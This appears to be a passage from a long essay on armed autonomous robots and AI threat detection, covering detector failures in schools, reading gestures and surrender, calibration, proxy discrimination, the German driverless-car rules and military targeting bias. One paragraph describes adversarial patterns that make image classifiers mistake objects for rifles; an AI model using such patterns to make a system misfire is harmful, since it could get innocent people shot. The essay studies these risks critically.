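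On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing one student and wounding another before he killed himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software was running but raised no alarm. The company says the software did not fail to recognise the gun, because the gun was never in view of a camera running it. That distinction matters to engineers improving the software, but for anyone relying on the system, a gun outside the cameras' view is still a false negative. A survivor has sued the company, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

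Human review also looks slow compared with ten shots in 17 seconds, since the reviewers at Kenwood took one to two minutes. ZeroEyes, a competing company, has analysts check each image, and the whole process reportedly takes less than five seconds. But its analysts also make mistakes. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the system took a middle school student's clarinet for a gun. The principal then asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the way the student held the clarinet played a part.

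Systems that scan for hidden weapons have done no better. In Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, Evolv scanners check about 14,000 people entering 27 high schools each morning. About 30 per cent set off an alert, or some 4,200 a day, nearly all for items like laptops and drink cans. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. In Utica, New York, a student carried a hunting knife past Evolv scanners in 2022 and later stabbed a classmate.

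A Pennsylvania high school tried sensors meant to detect concealed weapons from the way Wi-Fi signals bounce off people and their belongings. The school had hoped for 95 per cent accuracy but switched the system off because it kept confusing weapons with binders, metal bottles and battery packs. "It's not near 95%," the superintendent said, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

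Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied these systems, told Undark that firearm-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. The companies' own figures don't settle the question. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, "fake and real". Counting both is reasonable for a system that calls for help, since somebody should check on a student with a replica pistol, but a robot that shot in response to the same detections could have killed a child each time the gun was a replica.

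### Loaded, aimed and about to fire

Even a real gun is dangerous only if the person holding it can use it. A camera may show a finger on the trigger, but it cannot show whether there is a cartridge in the chamber, so the software has to treat the gun as loaded, as police officers are taught to do. Distance is easier to judge. A man with a kitchen knife thirty metres from the nearest pupil cannot stab anyone in the next second, and a laser scanner will measure that distance far more accurately than a frightened officer would.

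Imminence is also partly a matter of geometry. A robot can use the direction of a rifle barrel and the speed at which it is turning to calculate the earliest moment the man could hit a pupil, and it can safely keep looking until then. It can't tell from this calculation whether he will fire, because that depends on his intent.

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives an example in which better measurement would not help. Some people are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that shoot plastic pellets, in an abandoned building. A neighbour reports trespassers, and the police send in a drone. It detects a woman shooting a man with a rifle and fires a Taser at her. The drone correctly detects a rifle-shaped object, a person aiming it and a shot, but it does not recognise that everyone in the building has agreed to be shot at. A human visitor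 might have inferred this from the laughter, the goggles and the man walking away after he was hit.

If a designer programmed the software to treat goggles as a reassuring sign, an attacker could wear them to seem harmless. The same rifle also suggests a different level of danger in a school corridor, at a shooting range, and on a street in an American state where people may carry guns openly, so the robot has to know local law and custom as well as how to recognize a gun.

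### Whose reading of a gesture

People who design robots' interactions with humans normally try to prevent injuries. If a robot may hurt people on purpose, they must decide which human actions should lead it to do so, or rule out force altogether. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016), a philosopher who studies robots and war, calls this general difficulty the "deadly design problem". He thinks it might be possible to build a system that recognises some gestures, such as raised hands. But he argues that its designers would have to adopt a theory of what gestures mean, and the police and the public have different theories.

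A man stopped by an officer may reach into his jacket for his driving licence, thinking this is helpful, and the officer may see him reaching for a gun. At the 1992 trial of the officers who had beaten Rodney King in Los Angeles, the defence took the jury through a bystander's video frame by frame and presented King's small movements on the ground as attempts to get up and fight. Many people who watched the same video saw a man reacting to blows. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, some witnesses said Brown had raised his hands, while the officer said Brown had come towards him. Federal investigators found the accounts of surrender unreliable, but they had months to compare them with the physical evidence.

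Machine learning still requires people to choose between these readings. To train software to recognise threatening movements, someone must first label thousands of video clips as threatening or harmless. The software will learn the view of whoever labels the clips, whether police instructors or local residents. If residents do it, the software may not suit the next town.

Police officers can fairly claim expertise in reading gestures, since they have seen more people draw guns than most residents have. Asaro replies that a gesture is a form of communication, so if the police understand a movement differently from the people who make it, those people cannot know how to show that they are cooperating. Bolinger similarly argues that people must be able to know which behaviour invites a defensive response. For decisions about shooting, Asaro's argument is stronger than the appeal to police expertise.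 Police experience could still determine when the robot looks again, moves or calls an officer. If a man reached into his jacket, the robot would then have a reason to drive between him and the pupils, but it would have a reason to fire only if he drew a gun and pointed it at someone.

Asaro asks researchers in his field to stop designing robots that use violent force against people. *No Justice, No Robots* (2023) goes further and urges roboticists to refuse any collaboration with the police.

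### Recognising surrender

Cameras and current software can estimate where a person's hands, elbows and shoulders are, so raised hands are among the easier signs of surrender to detect. But a man may also raise his arms to throw a grenade, and a man with a broken arm may be unable to raise it. Soldiers also surrender by waving a white cloth, laying down their rifles or walking out of a trench. A heat-sensing camera can show that a motionless body is warm, but it cannot distinguish an unconscious man, whom the law protects, from one waiting in ambush.

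Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones by gesturing at the camera, but human operators were watching and understood them. Armies could agree on a signal that machines recognise easily, such as an arm movement or a radio beacon. Enemy troops would have to know it, trust it and be able to give it while under attack. If they used it to get close enough to kill, they would be committing a war crime, and the other side would have a reason to make its machines less likely to accept later surrenders.

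A weapon's inability to recognise surrender matters more when people have longer to surrender. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that an army may use an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise surrender if the target has little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. An ordinary missile can't recognise surrender either. A weapon that searches an area for an hour is more troubling, because people may give up at any point during that hour. This distinction is sensible, and it supports a strong objection to a patrolling police robot that cannot recognise surrender. The robot has time to give orders and watch the response, but it will shoot people who have obeyed it.

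### People who do not react as expected

In the earlier calculation, a man's failure to put the object down after a warning raised the probability that he was a threat from 0.5 to 0.93. A deaf man would not react to a spoken warning whether or not he was a threat, so the probability should stay at 0.5. A robot that did not detect his deafness would treat its own failure to communicate as evidence of hostility.

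A robot could make the same mistake with anyone who is having a seizure or a panic attack, is drunk or drugged, has dementia, or doesn't speak the language. Asaro worries that designers usually assume a healthy adult, and that allowances for everyone else are hard to build in. Some conditions have visible signs, though deafness usually doesn't. A camera can detect a wheelchair or a white cane, and software may notice an unsteady walk, but it could not easily tell whether the cause was drink, a stroke or a neurological illness.

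*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities* cites two cases in which human officers failed at this. In one, three officers in Sweden shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun. In the other, an officer fired at an autistic man who he believed was holding a therapist hostage. The paper places that shooting in California, but the description matches one in North Miami, Florida, in July 2016. There, the autistic man was holding a toy truck, and his therapist, Charles Kinsey, lay on the road with his hands in the air, calling out that it was a toy. The officer said he had aimed at the autistic man, but he hit Kinsey in the leg.

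A robot would also have difficulty recognising children. A depth sensor can measure a person's height to within a few centimetres, but height is a poor guide to age among teenagers. In November 2014, an officer in Cleveland, Ohio, shot twelve-year-old Tamir Rice within about two seconds of arriving, because he had an airsoft pistol. An officer then reported over the radio that the victim was perhaps twenty. The man who had called the police had said that the gun was probably fake and its owner probably a juvenile, but the dispatcher did not pass this on. As at Kenwood, the armed officers did not hear the correct judgement of the people with the best information. A robot connected directly to the emergency call could avoid that mistake, provided that its software retained both what the caller said and how certain he was.

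A designer can reduce the danger to people who do not respond to the robot's orders. The robot can give each order through a loudspeaker, a flashing light and a screen, in several languages, and demonstrate the gesture it wants. It can also give silence or stillness very little weight as evidence, and count only conduct such as raising the weapon. The robot would then be slower to recognise an attacker who stands still and says nothing, but that person hurts no one while standing still.

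### How well people do it

People make all of these mistakes too, and psychologists have measured one of them with a video game. Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, showed players photographs of everyday places in which a man suddenly appeared. He was Black or white, and he held either a pistol or a harmless object, such as a wallet, phone, camera or drink can. Players had to press one button to shoot an armed man and another to spare an unarmed one.

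When white students playing a shooting game had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to fire, race mainly affected their speed. They were quicker to shoot armed men who were Black and quicker to spare unarmed men who were white. When the limit was 630 milliseconds, race affected their errors. They shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, and they more often failed to shoot an armed man if he was white. In a community sample, Black and white players showed similar bias.

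In a later study, *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and other colleagues compared police officers with members of the public. The officers were faster and more accurate overall. Race still affected how fast they reacted, but unlike the public, they did not require less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white one.

The average effects are small. Mekawi and Bresin (2015) pooled 42 studies of this kind and found that players' threshold for shooting was about 0.19 standard deviations lower for Black targets. The result may not hold in more realistic conditions. In *The Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) had 80 police officers use modified handguns to respond to life-size video scenes. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. They knew researchers were watching,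 which may have made them more careful.

None of this gives a single human error rate for a robot to beat, because the rate depends on the design of the game. In the 2002 experiments, players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. With p as the chance that the man is armed, a player who wants the most points should shoot when

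10p − 20(1 − p) > 5(1 − p) − 40p

This simplifies to p > 1/3, a lower threshold than any of the three in the corridor, so the rules encouraged players to shoot on weak evidence. Half of the men in the game were also armed, whereas almost nobody in a school is. This base rate greatly affects how often a decision to shoot is wrong.

A fair comparison would give a machine and trained officers the same moving scenes, with realistic numbers of armed people and the same penalties. It should also let the machine wait, which is its main advantage. The 2002 results suggest that time pressure causes many human errors, so matching an officer's accuracy at 630 milliseconds would be a small achievement for a robot that could safely have watched for another three seconds.

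### Whether 0.9 means nine in ten

The firing threshold works as intended only if the robot's threat detector is well calibrated, so that about 90 per cent of the people it gives a threat probability of 0.9 are attackers. Suppose the detector gives 0.95 to 200 people, of whom only 120 are attackers. A robot with a threshold of 0.90 would fire at all 200, even though the true probability is 0.60, far below what its designers required. Image-recognition software often produces scores that are too high in this way, because developers train it mainly to choose the right label.

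A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If the base rate of threats were 10 in a million, a detector that gave everyone in the school that probability would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell an attacker from a teacher.

Developers can correct overconfident scores by comparing them with known outcomes. For a weapon detector, they can collect enough pictures of guns and phones to do this. For a threat detector, they would need, say, a hundred real people who had scored about 0.9. Even if 0.9 were the correct probability, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 84 to 96 attackers in that group. No school has had nearly that many attackers, so developers would have to use actors, who would behave the way the director thinks attackers behave.

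Scores that are well calibrated in a test can also become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. ZeroEyes trains its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, but an attacker may have a homemade one. Rain, smoke, a flickering light or a crumpled foil bag may produce images unlike anything in the training data. The software will still assign one of its existing labels, possibly with a high score. The head of the company behind the Pennsylvania sensors blamed "environmental challenges" for their unreliability. A corridor during a shooting, with alarms sounding and people running, would be a harder environment than a school entrance on an ordinary morning. Developers can add a separate check that detects unfamiliar images and makes the robot hold fire, but the robot would then also hold fire in some real attacks.

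An attacker may also deceive the sensors. The simplest way is to keep the weapon out of sight until the last moment, as the Nashville gunman did, perhaps without thinking about the cameras. Another is disguise. Patterns that mean nothing to people can also change what software recognises. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, printed a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. That classifier is old, but a robot's designers would have to expect people to look for similar weaknesses in a new one. A malicious person could use such a pattern to make the robot shoot someone else, so mistaking a harmless object for a weapon may be worse than missing a hidden gun.

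Adding a second kind of sensor, such as radar, to a robot's camera helps against both accidental errors and deliberate deception. A pattern that fools the camera will not make plastic reflect radar as steel does. But the designer has to decide what the robot does when the sensors disagree. If it could shoot whenever either sensor detected a threat, it would be easier to trick into shooting than a robot with only one of them.

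### What better sensors could supply

The clearest case for better hardware is detecting people behind the target. A laser scanner can locate every visible person in the corridor many times a second, and software can calculate whether a bullet that missed the target would hit any of them. An officer concentrating on a rifle may not notice them. However, a rifle bullet may go through a classroom wall and hit people the scanner cannot detect. Cameras in the classrooms could locate them, and if there are no cameras, the robot should assume that the rooms are full. It must also predict whether a frightened child will run across the line of fire, which no one can measure in advance.

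More cameras would have improved the chance of seeing the gun in Nashville, and another angle might have cleared up the confusion over the Doritos. Better sensors could also measure distance, barrel direction and hand position more exactly, but they would make the airsoft player look even more like a woman shooting a man. Her intent, the meaning of a stranger's gesture and the sincerity of a surrender depend on what people there take their actions to mean, so sharper pictures help only if someone has already decided how to interpret them.

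A designer can avoid some of that interpretation by requiring an event that is easier to identify, such as a shot fired at a person. A robot that waited for a shot would have spared the boy with the crisps, the student with the clarinet and Tamir Rice, but it would also let an attacker fire first. The gunman at Antioch fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A robot in the cafeteria following this rule might have stopped some of the later shots, but the first could have killed someone before the robot was allowed to act.

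## What the machine should not take into account

When deciding whether to fire, a robot should ignore nearly all the information it could look up about a person, even though some of it would make its predictions more accurate. Within a second of recognising the man in the school corridor, a robot connected to police databases could find his age, address, arrests and medical history. A company might also sell a single score that combined them.

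### Four grounds for exclusion

Some inputs, such as a person's salary or the price of the robot, are irrelevant to how likely that person is to shoot. Irrelevant inputs can be harder to notice in a composite score. Chicago's police used to keep a list that scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as either gunman or victim, so a high score could mean that someone was at risk of being shot rather than a threat to others.

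Other inputs are relevant to the threat but too unreliable to use. In 2016, California's state auditor found 42 people in a police gang database who, according to their records, were less than a year old when officers added them.

Using an input can also wrong a person, even if the input predicts well. Most people who carry out mass shootings are men, so a man's sex is evidence about him. But that evidence comes from what other men have done, and he cannot avoid having it count against him. Bolinger objects to treating a hooded sweatshirt as a sign of aggression, and the objection is stronger for sex and skin colour, which people cannot remove as they can clothing.

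People may also be able to manipulate an input. If an anonymous tip raises the threat probability, anyone with a grudge against a neighbour can make the robot more likely to shoot them by reporting them. Officers could do the same to a family they dislike by adding the family to the gang database.

A designer needs to know why a piece of information is excluded, because better data fixes only unreliability. Officers could still make malicious entries in a well-kept gang database, and even perfect statistics about men would describe other men rather than the man facing the robot.

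| Input | Main grounds for not letting it favour firing | Remaining use |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Wrongs the person; police records of it are skewed | Checking the robot's errors |
| Sex | Wrongs the person | Checking the robot's errors |
| Age | Wrongs the person; hard to judge from a camera | Restraint |
| Disability | Wrongs the person; software may mistake it for hostility | Restraint; checking errors |
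| Nationality | Wrongs the person; does not make anyone a combatant | Checking the robot's errors |
| Criminal record | Wrongs the person; may belong to someone else | Deciding where to look |
| Gang or risk score | Unreliable; open to manipulation; wrongs the person | None |
| Mental-health history | Unreliable; wrongs the person and deters treatment | Restraint |
| Social worth | Irrelevant | None |
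| The robot's own value | Irrelevant | None |
| Property | Irrelevant to whether a person will be hurt | Only where its loss would injure people |
| Political advantage | Irrelevant; open to manipulation by those in charge | None |

The criminal record is the most debatable exclusion, because a conviction for violence concerns the man's own conduct. But liability to harm depends on what he is doing now, and a court has already dealt with his earlier crimes. The robot would also have to recognise his face to find the record, and if it misidentified him, it would judge him by another man's record.

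A recent threat is better evidence than an old conviction. If a suspect wrote last night that he would attack this school, the message is about this attack, but it may be a forgery, or a hoax by a classmate using his account. The robot could reasonably use the message to decide which corridor to check first, but it should base the decision to fire on what it then observes.

The robot's rules can easily exclude political advantage, but it can still influence the ratings that people enter. A commander who wanted good news before an election could give a target the top rating for military necessity, and Arkin's governor would have no way to detect the motive.

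### The German rules for driverless cars

The closest thing to an official list of forbidden inputs comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which wrote twenty rules for the transport ministry. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, chaired the commission, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car executives and a bishop.

Rule 9 covers accidents that a car can no longer avoid. It strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save others. People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable.

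The commission distinguishes reducing the number of injuries from offsetting, which it closely resembles, because nobody knows whom the program will harm when engineers write it. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, including those who later die because of it. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. In an interview for *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, published by the Technical University of Munich, a commission member used the same reasoning to distinguish such programming from shooting down a hijacked airliner, whose passengers the authorities can identify.

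The commission still classed every killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong. Its members could not agree on what a car should do if several people were already in imminent danger and the only question was how to save the most people.

An armed robot in a school would often face that unresolved question. But the vaccination argument still helps its designers, because it works only if the program lowers everyone's risk equally. A robot that fires sooner at men, or at people from one district, doesn't meet that condition. A designer who wants to justify the robot by the number of lives it saves must therefore also exclude personal features.

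The comparison with cars is limited because Rule 9 mainly covers choices between people who have done nothing to lose their rights, whereas the robot must tell an attacker from a bystander. It can do so without breaking the rule if it relies on what each person does.

Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission admitted that the rule could go wrong, since damaging a road tanker might cause an oil spill and damaging the power grid might black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would work in most cases. A robot's program can handle such exceptions by counting the people the damage would injure and giving the property itself no weight. The loss of the robot likewise matters only if the robot could still have saved someone.

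### What forty million answers showed

Public opinion is less egalitarian than Rule 9. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) studied public opinion with an online game about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The player decides whether the car stays on course or swerves. Either choice kills one group of characters and spares another, with one to five characters in each group.

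The game varied nine things: whether the characters were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status; whether the pedestrians were crossing legally; and whether the car had to swerve to save a group. Players saw 13 dilemmas per session. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

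Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. Awad and colleagues note that the preference for the young conflicts with Rule 9. They warn that a government that gives children no special protection must be ready to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

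The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its players chose to take part, and the researchers advise policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. Players knew every character's age and fate, while a robot would have to guess both. The game also did not let players toss a coin or refuse to choose, so those who thought age should not count could not say so directly.

The preferences also varied by country. A group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, showed a much weaker preference for the young. Players from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally. A weapon that copied local preferences would therefore give the poor the least protection in the most unequal countries.

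Even a perfect survey would not settle whose lives should count for more. If nine-tenths of a town voted to count a homeless person's life at half the value of anyone else's, homeless people would still have a right to equal protection. A majority has a better claim to decide questions that affect everyone in the same way, such as whether the weight on innocent deaths should be five or ten. The preference for children is more respectable than the preference for executives, because it can be defended without contempt for anyone, on the grounds that children have more of their lives ahead of them and are less responsible for what they do. But the vote doesn't make those reasons any stronger or weaker.

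### Why deleting race is not enough

A designer who accepts that race must not affect the decision may delete it from the robot's records. Race can still affect who gets shot, as the following invented example shows.

A town has 2,000 Black residents and 8,000 white residents. Of these, 1,600 of the Black residents (80 per cent) and 800 of the white residents (10 per cent) live in one neighbourhood, Northside. The robot's data does not include race, but it includes a score for each neighbourhood, calculated from police records of violence.

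Suppose people in every part of town are equally likely to be attackers, but police patrol Northside more heavily, so they have recorded violent incidents there at twice the town's average rate per resident. The rate in the rest of the town is 0.68 times the average. The software multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker by the multiple for that person's part of town.

The robot's camera shows a person with a long object, and the robot estimates a threat probability of 0.85. The odds are 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.67 to 1.

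| | Northside resident | Resident of the rest of the town |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from the camera | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| Neighbourhood score | × 2 | × 0.68 |
| Resulting odds | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| Threat probability | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.90 | Fire | Hold |

If harmless people from all over the town carried tripods that looked exactly like this on camera, the robot would fire at 80 per cent of the Black residents among them and 10 per cent of the white ones. It has no data on anyone's race, and the camera detects no difference between them. Without the score, the robot would not fire at any of them.

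The neighbourhood score is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one. Deleting it too would help, but the camera image would still show skin colour. A person's name, language, phone or usual bus stop may also carry some of the same information, and machine-learning software is good at combining weak clues.

Designers would do better to start with no inputs and add only those they can justify. These could include the object in the person's hands, where it is pointing, how the hands are moving, the distance to other people, and whether anyone has fired. One program would extract these facts from the image, and a separate program, without access to the image, would use them to decide whether to fire.

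Even this would not guarantee equal treatment, because the first program might mistake a phone for a gun more often in a Black person's hand, as human players did under time pressure in Correll's experiments. The only way to find out is to test it on harmless people from each group and compare the false positives. The testers therefore need to know the race of everyone in the test pictures, and a police force that refused to record race anywhere could not tell whether its robot was discriminating.

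If attackers really were more common in one group, no imperfect detector could be well calibrated for both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in each. The designer would have to choose which of these to give up. For a weapon, equal false positive rates should come first, because they give innocent people in both groups the same risk of being shot by mistake.

### Statistics about people like him

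Suppose instead that the neighbourhood score is right, and attackers really are that much more common in Northside. Then 0.92 is the better estimate of the threat probability. With the corridor's other numbers unchanged, firing in ten such encounters would prevent about 13 deaths and kill about one innocent person. A designer who excludes the score is choosing to have the robot hold fire in all ten, at least until it has seen more.

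Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about a similar problem in criminal trials. In a standard example, a film shows 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacking a guard while one stands apart, but no faces are visible. Any given prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty. Most people think a court should not convict a prisoner on that figure alone, though they would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right less often.

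One explanation is that the eyewitness's evidence depends on what this prisoner did. If he had stood apart, the witness would probably have said so, but the figure would still have been 99 per cent. Similarly, if the man in the corridor were holding a tripod, a good enough camera would probably show it, but his address would be the same.

There are two good objections to applying this to a robot. First, the robot would be defending people rather than punishing a crime. If it spares a real attacker, people may die in the next few seconds, whereas a court that acquits a guilty prisoner leaves one crime unpunished. A defender can therefore act on evidence that would not support a conviction. Second, all of the robot's evidence is partly statistical. Developers know how reliable a gun detector is only from pictures of other people, and the probability that someone is a threat depends on the base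 rate, which is a statistic about everyone in the building.

Both objections are correct, so a complete ban on statistical evidence would be impossible. But the robot can use a base rate for the situation without using one for the kind of person. If teachers have reported shots, the chance of being an attacker goes up equally for everyone the robot meets. That raises everyone's risk of being shot by mistake but singles nobody out. A base rate for Northside residents, or for men, makes everyone in that group bear extra risk every day because of what others have done.

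The machine may shoot a person partly on statistical evidence if the statistics concern the situation and the reliability of its sensors, and if the person is also doing something threatening. It should not take into account statistics about people of that person's race, sex or neighbourhood.

This rule usually does less harm than the 13 deaths suggest, because evidence about conduct is much stronger than the neighbourhood score. The score doubled the odds that the man was a threat, while a second independent alarm from the 99 per cent detector described earlier would multiply them by 99, raising the probability from 0.85 to above 0.99 wherever he lived. The rule leads to deaths mainly when the robot has no time to check again. A city that adopts it should acknowledge those deaths, as it acknowledges the drawbacks of forbidding other police methods that might catch more criminals.

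### Bias in military targeting

Armies rely on statistics about groups more openly, because in war a person's membership of the enemy forces can make him a lawful target. When the enemy wears no uniform, targeting software has to use other signs. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, examines how such signs can cause errors. It draws on interviews with experts and a workshop where 15 participants worked through hypothetical cases, so its findings identify ways in which the software could go wrong, but not how often it does.

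*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of fighters use such cards and only 10 per cent of other people do. Using a card then multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by six. But if 60 per cent of migrant workers also use them, a card is no evidence that a migrant worker is a fighter, and the software will overestimate the odds by a factor of six for every migrant worker who uses one.

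Carrying a rifle is also an unreliable sign that someone is a fighter, because in some places groups of men carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate a festival. Some targeting practices relied on group traits before AI was involved. SIPRI (2024), citing research on counter-insurgency and drone warfare, gives the example of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. That assumption relies on sex, age and location, none of which shows that a particular man has joined an armed group.

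SIPRI warns that software with little data on people with sensory, intellectual or psychosocial impairments may similarly mistake their shouting or failure to respond for hostility.

Acheson (2025) argued in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. SIPRI describes one way this could happen. If software learns from its users' choices, an analyst who readily approves targets from one village will teach it to propose more targets there. Scale is another reason to take the argument seriously, because an army can install the same biased program on thousands of drones, while a prejudiced officer affects only the cases he handles.

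The law of war prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning unfavourable treatment based on race, sex, religion, opinion and similar criteria. This clearly protects prisoners and others in an army's power, but states and lawyers disagree about whether it also applies to the choice of targets. Some experts think commanders have wide discretion in deciding what a target looks like. SIPRI argues that this discretion does not extend to unreasonable criteria that cause foreseeable and systematic errors. By that standard, an army that knew of a large migrant workforce and still used phone cards as a main sign of the enemy would have a weak defence.

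Software can also fail to detect civilians. If its training pictures include no one in a wheelchair, it may not count wheelchair users when estimating how many civilians are near a target. If it uses phone signals to find civilians, it will miss people without phones. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict, so data from before a war soon becomes misleading.

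Excluding disability from the data would make this failure worse. Developers have to include disabled people in the training and test data so that the software can recognize them, and then prevent it from treating disability as a sign of hostility. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that this has a drawback, since an army must put a local population under more surveillance to represent it accurately.

Bruun and Bo would limit autonomous weapons to situations that don't require judgements about human activity and characteristics, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects with no civilians nearby. The ICRC (2026) proposes a similar law, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a house that the enemy is using as a temporary command post. To recognise such a house,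 software would have to interpret the comings and goings of people who might be attending a prayer meeting.

The proposal would remove most of the inputs discussed here from autonomous weapons, because software can recognise a tank without anyone's age, sex or phone records. States have not adopted it. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the rules their experts are to develop by 2028 may not be legally binding.

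### Inputs that may only restrain

Childhood, disability and mental illness should never make a robot more willing to shoot someone, but a designer may want them to make it less willing. A factor that works in only one direction is hard to fit into a probability calculation, because if being a child makes a person less likely than average to be an attacker, being an adult must make him more likely.

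A rule that uses sex only to protect girls could make a robot quicker to shoot boys. Suppose 95 per cent of school attackers are male, and so are half of the people in the building. Being female then divides the odds that someone is the attacker by ten, and being male multiplies them by 1.9. A programmer might lower the odds for girls but leave the boys' odds unchanged. The robot's probabilities would then be too low on average. When developers next corrected its scores against known outcomes, they would raise them, including the scores for boys.

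A designer can avoid this by leaving the threat probability alone and changing the moral weights. The strictest rule in the corridor gave a real attacker's death no weight, on the ground that he was liable to be killed. A child is less responsible for an attack, so on McMahan's account there is a weaker case for treating him as fully liable. Suppose the robot counts a child attacker's death once, like the death of a pupil it fails to save. The rule becomes

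p × n × e > w × [(1 − p) × k + b] + p × k

With the same numbers as before, the threshold for firing at a child rises from 0.90 to about 0.99. The robot needs stronger evidence before it shoots a child, but its estimate of what the child will do and its threshold for adults stay the same. A one-way rule of this kind is coherent because it governs what the robot does rather than what it predicts.

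Rule 9 rules out any distinction by age, so read literally it would forbid a higher threshold for using force against children. But the German commission was thinking of a car that has to hit one innocent person or another. A higher threshold for children does not make the robot pick one innocent victim over another. It puts the attacker's potential victims at more risk, and in a school most of them are children too.

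For that reason childhood can't be a complete exemption. The gunman at Antioch High School was 17, and a robot that never fired at anyone under 18 could not have shot him, no matter how many pupils he was killing. Armed groups would also have a reason to send children to attack places that such robots guarded. When the robot is unsure of a person's age, as it often will be, it should use the higher threshold. Some young-looking adults would then get more protection than the designers intended, but that is a much smaller mistake than taking a twelve-year-old for an adult.

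Disability is different because it can change what a person's behaviour means. If the robot gives little weight to anyone's silence, it doesn't need to know who is deaf. The school then doesn't need to give an armed machine a list of its disabled pupils, which the machine could use against them after a later software update.

The same concern applies to psychiatric records. If a man is ill, his mother may be able to phone the police and tell them, and the robot could then prefer an electric shock to a bullet. She might be lying to protect him, just as an attacker might sit in a wheelchair to look harmless. Neither trick should stop the robot from firing altogether. Once the man in the wheelchair shoots at someone, the threat probability will pass 0.99 and the higher threshold will no longer protect him, but his first shot may already have killed a pupil.

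## Whether a machine should make this decision at all

Suppose designers had solved every problem described so far, so that the robot in the school corridor recognises weapons, its probabilities are well calibrated, and it ignores race and address. In a thousand encounters with people who seem to be armed, it would kill two harmless people, while the best police officers would kill ten and stop the same number of attackers. No such machine exists, but imagining one is useful because it removes the objections to armed robots that are really about inaccuracy. Anyone who still objects has to explain why a human should make the decision even though eight more harmless people would die.

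### Fewer wrongful deaths

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, made the main argument for delegating the decision in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). It has four steps:

1. Soldiers sometimes kill people they have no right to kill, partly because they are frightened, angry or exhausted.
2. Engineers can build a machine that has no such feelings and no need to protect itself.
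3. In some situations, that machine could therefore break the rules less often than soldiers do.
4. If two shooters would do a job equally well, commanders should send the one that wrongly kills fewer people.

There is good evidence for the first step. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those who reported a lot of anger were about twice as likely to admit this. The true figure was probably higher, since troops were reporting their own misconduct, but most of the abuse was much less serious than killing.

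Arkin also cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The navy's investigators concluded that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

Arkin's argument is weakest where it compares an autonomous robot with a frightened soldier. Much of the benefit comes from keeping people out of the line of fire, which a remote-controlled robot does without letting software decide. Arkin's defenders can reply that remote operators still get tired and angry, react slowly and lose their radio links. That is true, but it limits the argument to cases where an operator would be too slow, too unreliable or out of contact.

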